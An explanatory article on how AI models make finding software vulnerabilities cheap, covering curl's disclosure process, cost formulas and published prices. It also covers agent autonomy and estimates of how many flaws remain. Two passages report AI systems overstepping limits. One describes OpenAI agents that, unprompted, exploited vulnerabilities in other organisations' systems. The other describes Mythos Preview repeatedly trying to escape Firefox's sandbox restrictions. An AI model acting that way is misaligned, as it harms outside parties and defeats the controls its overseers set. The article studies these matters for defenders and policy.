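# What happens to software when finding security flaws becomes nearly free

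## How a software flaw is found, reported and repaired

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to read private data, crash a service or take control of a machine. Most mistakes in software are ordinary bugs, which annoy users but are of no use to an attacker. Programmers and the people who look for flaws share a routine for handling vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a flaw tells the programmers in private, the programmers repair it, and the public learns of the flaw and the repair at about the same time. This routine took shape when finding flaws needed rare skill and a lot of time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in this field, recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without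 human help. Checking such findings, repairing the code and getting the repaired version onto people's machines still take human work.

### From discovery to release

One ordinary flaw in curl, a tool that transfers data to and from servers, shows who finds, reports and repairs flaws. curl is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change its code. Its core, libcurl, is a library, a component that other programmers build into their own products. The people responsible for an open source project are its maintainers, and many of them are unpaid.

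The flaw was in the code curl runs when a proxy (an intermediary server) refuses to carry a connection that uses TELNET, an old protocol. While closing the failed transfer, curl used a block of memory it had already released. Programmers call this a use after free, and it is dangerous because an attacker who fills the block in the meantime may be able to control the program. According to curl's notice, *CVE-2022-43552* (2022), the TELNET mistake entered the code on 7 September 2006, and a matching one for the SMB file-sharing protocol followed in 2014.

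The proxy flaw stayed in curl for sixteen years. *The 2022 curl security audit* (2022), by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, describes how it was found. With a grant from the Open Source Security Foundation, the security firm Trail of Bits spent 380 paid hours on curl in the autumn of 2022, and its engineers added about a week of their own. One of them asked as a joke whether anyone had tried typing a long row of As after the command. The joke led the team to try fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing curl continuously since 2017, but nobody had set it to test the command line. Trail of Bits' *cURL audit* (2023) reports that the team's fuzzer ran for a month on a 32-core machine and found most of its bugs in the first few hours. It found the proxy flaw after the engineers had finished their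 written report, because they had left it running.

A crash found by a fuzzer is a candidate report, a suspicion nobody has checked yet. It becomes a validated finding once the maintainer or an independent expert confirms a real vulnerability. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that public debate lumps these together as "bugs" and counts them as if they had equal worth. In the curl audit, for example, Trail of Bits described four memory problems, but only two became catalogued vulnerabilities. The maintainers also fixed the memory leaks but considered them harmless.

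Trail of Bits reported the proxy flaw on 7 November 2022. curl takes such reports through HackerOne, a company that runs private channels for them. Stenberg describes what happens next in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Someone on a team of seven maintainers usually answers within the hour. The team then triages the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do first. This takes a few hours to several days, and most reports turn out not to describe a security problem. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four reports a week.

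Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it once a fix is out or after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. In return, the finder gets credit in the public notice and sometimes a bug bounty, which is a payment for a valid report. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. curl once offered bounties too, but under its current policy it gives no rewards.

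The maintainers rated the proxy flaw "low", the bottom of their four levels, mainly because an attacker would have only a very short time to use it. Stenberg wrote the repair. curl publishes a new version every eight weeks, so a fix never waits longer than that for release. For low and medium flaws, the team adds the repair to the public code early, without mentioning security, to allow time for testing. For anything worse, it holds the repair back until about 48 hours before release. On 12 December the project warned the makers of Linux and similar systems through a closed mailing list. It released the repaired version, 7.87.0, with the public notice on 21 December, 44 days after the report.

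Other software takes longer. The Zero Day Initiative passes outside finders' reports to vendors and allows them 120 days. For these reports, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Between 2020 and 2023, Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders.

A flaw sometimes becomes public before it is fixed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traced flaws in software libraries and found that 77.56% became public after the vendor had made a fix available and 7.55% before. Even when a fix exists, a corrected line of code in a public repository is of little use to most people until someone packages it as a release. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counted 106 vulnerabilities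 in Java libraries that became public before a repaired release was out, and projects that relied on those libraries waited weeks to months for a repaired version to install.

### The public record and its score

Each published vulnerability gets a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in a public catalogue. Authorised organisations, called issuers, publish these records, usually for software they are responsible for. HackerOne issued the record for the proxy flaw, and curl has since become an issuer itself. After a record is published, the US government's National Vulnerability Database adds structured details, and other databases copy the record and extend it further, as *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

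One of the added details is a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst picks values for a few properties, such as how hard the attack is and whether it exposes data, and a formula turns them into two partial scores. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-43552 (GCVE-0-2022-43552)* (2023), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 2.2 for ease of attack and 3.6 for damage. The formula adds the unrounded values and rounds the total up to 5.9, or "medium". That is one step higher than the "low" rating given by the people who knew the code.

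Many companies run scanners that compare installed software with the CVE catalogue, and some must by contract clear every warning by a deadline. Windows includes a copy of curl, and scanners began to flag a flaw in it early in 2023. Stenberg reports in *deleting system32\curl.exe* (2023) that some users deleted or replaced the file, then found that Windows would no longer install updates. In July 2024, nineteen months after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA still had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

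### From release to installed machines

The curl team finished repairing the flaw on 21 December 2022, but almost nobody gets curl directly from the team. Makers of operating systems and appliances take a copy, test it and ship it with their own products, and each had to repair its copy separately. OSV's *CVE-2022-43552* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, links to 37 notices about the flaw from 14 distributors.

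Some distributors move to the new version. Others backport the fix, applying only the repair to the older release their customers run so that nothing else changes. Roy (2022) opened the ticket *CVE-2022-43552 curl* for the Linux system Fedora on the morning of the release, and Fedora closed it five days later with backports to two older versions. Red Hat (2023) took until May to backport the fix for its business customers.

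| Product | Repair shipped | Days after curl's release | Form of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedora 36 and 37 | 26 December 2022 | 5 | Backport to curl 7.82.0 and 7.85.0 |
| macOS Ventura | 27 March 2023 | 96 | Part of system update 13.3 |
| Windows | 11 April 2023 | 111 | Move to curl 8.0.1 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 16 May 2023 | 146 | Backport to curl 7.61.1 |

On 6 March 2023, an administrator asked on Microsoft's forum whether a patch was coming (Hori, 2023, *CVE-2022-43552 Curl Vulnerability with Windows Server*). The useful answer arrived on 11 April, with a warning that any copy of curl installed elsewhere on the machine by other software would need its own update. Red Hat did not automatically backport the fix to its older products. In August 2023, Petr Pisar explained on curl's mailing list that Red Hat closes low-severity flaws by default in products at that stage of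 their life, though customers could still ask for a backport. Siemens also lists the flaw for certain factory controllers. These are operational technology, computers that control physical equipment, and updating them may mean stopping a production line.

After a fix is released, it still has to be installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and users having it. Lbath and colleagues note that large organisations can take more than six months to get a patch for ordinary desktop software onto 90% of their machines. For this flaw, the private stage lasted six weeks, while the public stage lasted months and has probably not ended on some machines.

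### Three assumptions

The arrangement makes sense if few people can find flaws, so that those who do deserve special treatment; if nobody else is likely to find a reported flaw soon; and if attackers need time to turn a fix into an attack.

Private channels, quick replies, credit and bounties are justified because the skill to find flaws is scarce. Experts spent well over 380 hours on curl and found two vulnerabilities, which Stenberg took as good news about the code. Buyers of attacks offered far more money for the same skill. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker was publicly offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix yet available. Such prices are for a reliable, exclusive exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack, which is a much more finished product than a bug report.

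An embargo is harmless only if the flaw stays secret. One estimate puts the yearly chance of a collision, in which someone else independently finds a privately held zero-day, at about 5.7%. curl's history is consistent with a low figure. During the 2022 Trail of Bits audit, other people reported three security problems that the auditors had missed. Between an earlier audit in 2016 and the 2022 one, curl fixed 71 other vulnerabilities, 42 of which had been in the code that the 2016 auditors examined. When several skilled people search the same 150,000 lines and find different flaws, any one flaw is fairly unlikely to be rediscovered, but a great many remain.

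The assumption about attackers was the weakest of the three even before AI. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the mistake was, then exploit it on any machine that hasn't installed the fix. A vulnerability in this state, with a fix that is public but not installed everywhere, is called an n-day. The security firm Mandiant found that the mean time from patch to first observed attack was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, already much shorter than the half year a desktop patch could take to spread. By 2023 it had fallen to 5 days, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Models may shorten it further, since in demonstrations they have built exploits from public fixes within hours.

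### What happens when one step becomes free

Suppose a project has one person who takes ten days to find each flaw and another who takes one day to repair it. In 100 working days, the first finds ten flaws and the second fixes all ten, sitting idle for the other 90 days. Finding is the limit, so speeding it up makes the software safer. If finding a flaw takes one day, the project fixes 100 flaws. If it takes a hundredth of a day, the first person finds 10,000 flaws, but the project still fixes only 100, and the other 9,900 wait in a queue. Even if finding took no time, the project could fix only one flaw per working day.

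One November morning, curl received an automated email from an Anthropic scanner that the project had agreed to try. Stenberg writes that it listed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which the scanner rated low, and 23 ordinary bugs. If each vulnerability took a maintainer one day to check, repair and document, all 45 would take nine weeks of full-time work, a week longer than curl's release cycle. A volunteer working one day a week would need most of a year. In a project with a 90-day embargo, that volunteer would finish about a dozen before the rest became public without a fix.

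Pesoli and colleagues put the same point in terms of cost. The cost of a validated finding is the cost of generating candidates plus the cost of checking them, divided by the number that prove real:

cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N × π)

Here C_G is the cost of generating candidates, C_V the cost of checking them, N the number of candidates and π the share that are genuine. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each of 200 candidates, and a quarter are genuine, checking costs $20,000 and yields 50 findings. Each finding then costs $400 even when C_G is zero. A fix that the maintainer accepts costs more, because it also takes time to write, review and release. A worse scanner lowers π, which raises the cost per finding, and the people who do the checking bear the increase.

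The figure of one day per fix is an assumption and can change. One repair sometimes removes several flaws, trivial ones can wait, and models can draft patches as well as find flaws. But faster repair shifts the bottleneck to review and release, and faster releases shift it to the administrators who must decide when to restart their servers.

How far events will follow the arithmetic is in dispute. Lbath and colleagues collected 503 statements about the consequences from AI companies, vendors, maintainers, agencies and researchers; some expect a surge that maintainers cannot absorb, others that flaws will run out once someone has swept the existing code. Four forecasts matter most for the people along the path that the curl flaw took:

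1. Volunteer maintainers will receive more reports than they can check and repair.
2. Confidential disclosure will break down, because other people will find the same flaws before the embargo ends.
3. Equipment that its owners cannot patch, much of it operational technology, will stay exposed to attackers who can find its flaws cheaply.
4. Rewriting old code in memory-safe languages, such as Rust, which rule out most errors in the use of memory, will become economically unavoidable.

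## What it now costs to find a flaw

All four forecasts assume that finding flaws has become cheap. Published costs range from about $4 to about $1,280 per flaw, and much of that range comes from differences in what people count as a find.

### How an agent looks for flaws

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a compiler, so that it can try things and act on the results. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes a typical workflow with five stages. The agent reads the code, guesses at a specific mistake in it, writes a harness (a small program that runs the suspect code in isolation), uses the harness to test the guess, and decides how serious the result is. An ordinary program with no AI in it moves the agent from one stage to the next and calls in a person if the agent gets stuck. At each stage the model starts afresh, reads a log of the work so far,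 and has to finish by picking a verdict from a fixed list, which stops it from dropping an investigation because the code looks fine.

Other teams divide the work differently. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small, cheap model to guess at flaws and a stronger one to write a test to prove each guess. A tool that detects memory errors in a running program then confirmed or rejected the guess, so the result didn't depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme with Trail of Bits, starts from vulnerabilities that are already public and searches for the same mistake elsewhere. Each candidate must pass two checks for false alarms, a check for duplicates and a final check before anyone reports it.

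Models are still weak at the last stage, deciding which findings deserve a report. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that set up fuzzing for a dozen entry points of zlib, a widely used compression library, without step-by-step instructions. But the firm's engineers found that models struggle to tell when a finding is severe enough to report.

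### The cost model

Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

total cost = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G and C_V are again the costs of generating and validating candidates, where validating includes reproducing each one and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of proving impact, meaning that an attacker could do real harm with the flaw. C_R is the cost of the repair package, which consists of tests, a draft patch and an explanation. C_T is the cost of triage, which in this model covers the time the recipient spends ranking, reviewing and releasing the fix.

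Only generation depends mainly on the price of AI:

C_G = q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools

Here q is the number of runs, T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes in each run, r_in and r_out are the prices per token, and C_tools is the cost of the machines. In spring 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for its model Claude Opus 4.6. A run that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $12.50 in tokens, and a thousand such runs would cost $12,500.

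Validation costs N × h × w, where h is the hours spent on each of the N candidates and w the checker's hourly cost. Putting this into the formula for the cost per validated finding gives:

cost per validated finding = C_G / (N × π) + (h × w) / π

The second term, the checking cost per finding, no longer contains N, so producing more candidates does not lower it. It depends only on how long a check takes, what the checker costs and the share π of candidates that turn out to be real.

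curl offers a case with real numbers. In 2025 two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, raised 809 possible issues in its code. The maintainers reached the end of the list in October, and according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, about 15% were confirmed problems, which the team fixed. That is roughly 121. If each check took an hour at $100, the checking took 809 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work, and cost $80,900. Each real problem then cost $667 to confirm. A scanning bill of $10,000 would add only $83 to that.

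The result moves a lot with the share that is real and rather less with the hourly cost. This table keeps the time at one hour per candidate and leaves out generation:

| Share of candidates that are real | Checker costs $100 an hour | Checker costs $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 15% (the curl list) | $667 | $1,667 |
| 50% | $200 | $500 |
| 90% | $111 | $278 |

Pesoli and colleagues assume that each check takes between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking the curl list cost between $333 and $3,333 per real problem. Volunteers spend the same hours unpaid.

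Most of the 121 problems were ordinary bugs, but the model is meant to count vulnerabilities. If one in ten was a vulnerability, confirming each vulnerability cost ten times as much as confirming each problem, or $6,667 at the middle setting of one hour and $100. Tools that report everything odd in a program can help its maintainers and still be an expensive way to find vulnerabilities.

A search of Firefox in early 2026 did better. Claude Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 of them (19.6%) as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity. Under the same assumptions, checking the reports would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, though nobody has published the actual hours.

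### The published prices

Lbath and colleagues chart the cost of a validated finding over time. Their sources include DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a cheap reproduction of its results and a large OpenAI search of Linux. These sources measure rather different things.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, prohibited human help during the contest. The organisers planted flaws in real projects. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second and won $3 million, says teams scored points for finding vulnerabilities, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. Each system had a fixed budget, and Theori, which came third, notes that spending did not affect the score. Teams had no reason to economise, so any cost per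 flaw from the contest is probably higher than it had to be.

In June 2026 the company RunSybil announced that it had reproduced top results from the contest for $600, using publicly available models. Reproducing a result is easier than finding a flaw for the first time, because someone already knows there is something to find. Pesoli and colleagues argue that repeating a known find is a useful test of a system but a poor measure of what discovery costs, because much of that cost comes from searching in the wrong places.

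The same objection applies to the lowest price being quoted. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* (2026) reports a test of seven public models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. The results are good evidence that the price is falling fast, but the company selling the test chose a target with a known flaw.

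OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an open-ended search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Scout agents and analyst agents look for flaws, and later stages validate each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. One run found 948 validated flaws and produced patches for them, for $1.2 million in model charges. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

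The 948 are the flaws for which the agents built a working exploit. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), the system found 1,724 flaws in all. Dividing the same bill by 1,724 gives about $700 per flaw. Neither figure includes the cost of OpenAI's engineers or of the kernel maintainers who have to review the patches.

| Search | Price | What the price bought |
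|---|---|---|
| Xint, one V8 flaw, September 2026 | $4 | One flaw that the testers knew was there |
| Hou and colleagues, nine projects | $18 to $46 per project | A scan with automatic confirmation |
| Anthropic, OpenBSD operating system, spring 2026 | At most $417 to $833 per finding | Reported findings, with no count of how many were serious |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, November 2026 | About $1,280 per flaw | A validated flaw, a working exploit and a draft patch |

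Pesoli and colleagues estimated the OpenBSD figure from Anthropic's statement that a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings, which they took to mean 24 to 48. The run that found the most famous of these flaws cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Lbath and colleagues expect the cost of finding a flaw to keep falling, eventually by a factor of about 4.7 a year. At that rate, a flaw that cost $1,280 to find one year would cost about $270 to find the next. Experts' hourly rates will not fall nearly as fast.

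### How well agents work unaided

Lbath and colleagues compare systems on two scales. Autonomy measures how much of the job is left to people, the way engineers grade self-driving cars. Correctness is the share of delivered results that the recipient or an independent reviewer confirms. For discovery, correctness is π in the cost formula.

| Autonomy | The system can | Correctness | How often results hold up |
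|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Do nothing useful in the task | C0 | Most do not, so the level does not count |
| A1 | Advise a person who does everything | C1, capable | Most do, but each needs checking |
| A2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies | C2, expert | As often as an expert's, or about 90% |
| A3 | Do the whole task, with help setting up or when stuck | C3, audited code | As C2, in code that experts and fuzzers had studied for years |
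| A4 | Do the whole task on a given target, unaided | | |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many over long periods | | |

In early 2024 models mostly worked at A2, doing single steps in systems that people had designed. By mid-2025 an agent from the company XBOW had reached A4 at the capable level. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them through HackerOne, and the companies that received them judged 72% of 886 to be genuine. In August 2025 a system for Android apps reached expert correctness, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation reached A5 when, without instructions to do so, they found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems over days to weeks.

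These ratings record the best published results. Companies have little reason to publicise a search that produced mostly false alarms, so an average user will probably do worse. Correctness also leaves out any flaws an agent missed, which nobody can count in real software. AI agents assigned the ratings after reading the sources. Two researchers scored 16 entries by hand and at first agreed with the agents on only 10. After the researchers spelled out their rules and the agents rescored everything, the researchers and agents agreed on 15 of the 16 highest levels.

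The largest outside check covers vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners and also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in those open-source projects the model found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid.

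At that rate, a one-hour check at $100 costs $110 per valid finding, a sixth of the curl figure. The model's severity ratings were less reliable. The reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%) as high or critical, so more than a third were either wrong or less serious than the model had rated them. The reviewers looked only at candidates in the top two severity classes, and the rate for the other 16,800 or so could differ.

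### Who can do it

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it feared misuse. How much time this gained depends on how one measures the delay before others catch up. The shortest estimate is four months, which is how far the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), behind the leading American models. GLM 5.3 also came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

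Lbath and colleagues find that open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10, when they compare the best scores on twelve security benchmarks. The lag is longer when they look for the first documented use on real software. Open-weight systems took about 10 months to match the first unaided system at capable correctness and nearly 14 at expert correctness.

The four-month figure follows one unusually strong model, while the benchmark figure averages over many. The longest delay also includes the time needed to build a workflow around an open model, run it on real code, get the findings confirmed and publish the result, so Lbath and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Attackers don't need to publish, so the shorter estimates are safer for planning a defence.

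The public record suggests that many more people are already finding flaws. CVE records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 distinct finders, 2.6 times the 3,987 credited a year earlier. Finders who had not been credited in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%. The records can't establish that AI caused the increase, though it is the obvious explanation. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and few name the tool used.

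Some security researchers think that restricting Mythos Preview achieved little from the start. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, published in May 2026, Schneier pointed to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that found Mythos comparable to GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. He added that a smaller, cheaper model did as well if the user supplied more structure. A month later, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

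In 1998 Provos wrote the OpenBSD code in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw. He later found the same flaw with his own open-source workflow, using two public Claude models and GLM 5.1, an earlier open-weight model. He says an audit costs tens to low hundreds of dollars, and he reaches a similar view, that finding vulnerabilities is a problem of organising the work, which any motivated attacker can solve.

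Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview are narrower than the reputation Schneier was attacking. It agrees that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they can't find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview. Its main evidence comes from side-by-side runs, summarised in HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. Across about a thousand open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.6 caused around 275 crashes in the two mildest categories and one more serious crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 mild crashes and a handful of more serious ones, and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Mozilla also fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148.

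Many of the successful reproductions started from flaws that Anthropic had already made public. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the security company Vidoc used patched examples because outsiders could inspect nothing else. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran two small open-weight models over about 50 files around a known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and both at first seemed to miss it. Finding a known flaw again is easier than discovering it, so these tests do not settle whether the cheaper models would have found the flaws unprompted. But Schneier and Provos were right that ordinary users could already find serious flaws in spring 2026, which is the point that matters for policy. By September, a downloadable model was close to Mythos Preview even at building exploits.

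### What stays expensive

Generating candidate flaws is nearly free, but validating them still takes money or time. Checking all 23,019 of Anthropic's candidates at an hour each would take one person more than eleven years. Automatic tests can do part of this work, particularly for memory errors, where a program either misuses memory or does not. They help less with logic errors, such as letting the wrong user approve a payment, because a checker has to know what the program was supposed to allow.

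Proof of impact is a further cost. In the cost model it raises the price twice, since someone has to pay for the extra work and some genuine flaws then drop out:

cost per finding with proven impact = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × π × π_e)

π_e is the share of genuine flaws that an attacker could exploit in realistic conditions. If a search costs $100 per genuine flaw and assessing each one costs another $100, a π_e of one half brings the price to $400. OpenAI's Linux search, where agents exploited 55% of the flaws they identified, shows that agents can now do this work at scale on at least one important target.

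Reliable attacks on well-defended targets remain the most expensive to build. In an Anthropic experiment on Firefox, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 in total produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version with security features removed. Firefox's other defences would have stopped both. Mozilla's engineers later saw in their logs that Mythos Preview had repeatedly tried to escape the browser's restrictions by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. An attack on an up-to-date phone or browser usually has to chain several flaws together, work every time and escape notice. Xint estimates that AI labs spend tens of thousands of dollars on building such chains. That is far more than it costs to find a single flaw, and far less than the millions that brokers offer for a reliable chain.

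## Estimating how many flaws are left to find

The number of flaws in software determines whether cheap searching causes a temporary or a permanent surge in reports to maintainers. If the number is limited, reports will tail off once people have thoroughly searched the existing code, but if it is practically unlimited, they will keep coming for as long as anyone pays for the searches.

### Sparse or plentiful

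In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, an essay on whether American spies should report the flaws they discover or keep them for attacks. If flaws are sparse, he argued, rivals may well hold the same ones, so each fix takes away a flaw they could have used. If flaws are plentiful, the American and Chinese collections will hardly overlap, and fixing one flaw does little to slow a criminal looking for another. Schneier thought that flaws were probably plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others.

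Dan Geer, then head of security at the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel, argued in a keynote that August, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. He proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of flaws and publish whatever it bought, which only makes sense if the supply can run out.

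The number of flaws left to find is still an open question. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) lists it among the unknowns that will decide whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (Gaynor, 2026) warns that the number is hard to estimate and that people tend to assume the past rate of discovery will continue.

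Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method works for flaws up to a point. Suppose two teams search a program independently and each finds 50 flaws, 10 of which are the same. Team A found a fifth of team B's flaws, so it has presumably found about a fifth of all of them, which puts the total near 250:

total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (50 × 50) / 10 = 250

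The estimate is too low if the teams search in similar ways. Two people running the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, and if they share 40 of their 50, the formula gives a total of only 63. It also leaves out any flaw that neither team's tools can detect, so it only estimates how many flaws today's tools can find, which may be far fewer than exist. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security reports, said in spring 2026 that every day two people were reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. These duplicates could mean that few flaws are left, or just that everyone is using similar tools.

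### What three studies of older code found

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) tested whether finding flaws depletes the supply. Rescorla took flaws from a public US government database and grouped them by the age of the code and by product, including four operating systems. If the supply were being depleted, the rate of new discoveries in each group should have fallen as the software aged. He made assumptions that favoured a decline wherever he could, and still found no clear one. He concluded that the benefit of looking for flaws was hard to demonstrate, since every published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is.

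Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a more hopeful answer a year later, in *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006). They chose OpenBSD, whose developers audit their own code, and traced each reported flaw through fifteen versions and seven and a half years to the version that had introduced it. By the end, 61% of the lines of code had stayed unchanged since the study began, and 62% of the reported flaws had already been present then. Reports of these old flaws showed a statistically significant but slow decline, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The audits missed some flaws, including the one in Provos's 1998 code that Mythos Preview found 27 years later.

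In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long flaws survive in several large open source projects. It is hard to tell when a particular flaw was introduced, so they used a rule that is unreliable for single flaws but accurate on average over many. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from roughly two years in Chromium, the code behind Chrome, to seven in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the web relies on.

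The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of being found in the coming year does not depend on its age. For an average lifetime of four years, that chance is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22%. But a sample of discovered flaws leaves out the ones that take longest to find. According to RedMonk's *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill* (2026), an AI system from the company AISLE found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, some of which had been there for 25 to 27 years.

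Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the flaws people fixed were getting older from year to year, partly because the code was ageing. If a program's old flaws were running out, the flaws being fixed should get newer instead. OpenBSD shows that steady auditing of code that changes little can reduce the number of flaws left to find, but most software changes faster and gets less attention.

### Fuzzing, an earlier surge

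Finding flaws has suddenly become easier before. In 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when noise on the line kept adding stray characters that crashed ordinary programs. He then had his students feed programs random characters on purpose. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990) reports that this crashed more than 24% of the almost 90 programs they tested on seven versions of Unix. When Miller's group repeated the test in 1995, between 15% and 43% of the programs on commercial versions of Unix still failed.

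Random characters rarely get far into a program, because most programs reject malformed input at once. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets around this by keeping the inputs that make progress:

1. The programmer compiles the program with small markers that record which parts of the code run.
2. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as ordinary image files.
3. It picks one, changes it slightly, for example by flipping some bits or splicing in part of another file, and runs the program on the result.
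4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
6. It returns to step 3, often thousands of times a second.

Suppose a program continues only if a file starts with four particular bytes. A blind fuzzer has one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing all four on each try. If the program checks them one at a time, a coverage-guided fuzzer detects when it gets the first byte right, keeps that input and starts on the next byte. It needs about 256 tries per byte, or about a thousand in all, not counting tries that change other parts of the file.

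Michał Zalewski's fuzzer AFL, released in 2013, made this method popular. libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler tools, later made it faster by calling one function repeatedly within a single running program. Gaynor recalls when these tools became good enough that almost any code that reads structured data was sure to yield vulnerabilities. Google then turned fuzzing into a permanent service. OSS-Fuzz has run fuzzers on open source projects since late 2016, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel by sending it long sequences of odd requests.

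In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects. Discoveries in a project came in sudden spikes separated by long quiet stretches, rather than declining smoothly. Ding and Le Goues compared this to punctuated equilibrium in evolution, where species stay much the same for ages and then change quickly. A spike can come from new code or from someone pointing the fuzzer at code it had never reached, as Trail of Bits did with curl's command line.

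Fuzzing kept finding bugs in software that keeps changing. According to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues, syzbot reported 8,387 kernel bugs from 2019 to 2023, about 1,700 a year, long after the technique was new. If AI follows the same course, each project will see a large first wave of discoveries, then a lower but persistent flow, with further waves when the tools improve.

### What more computing buys

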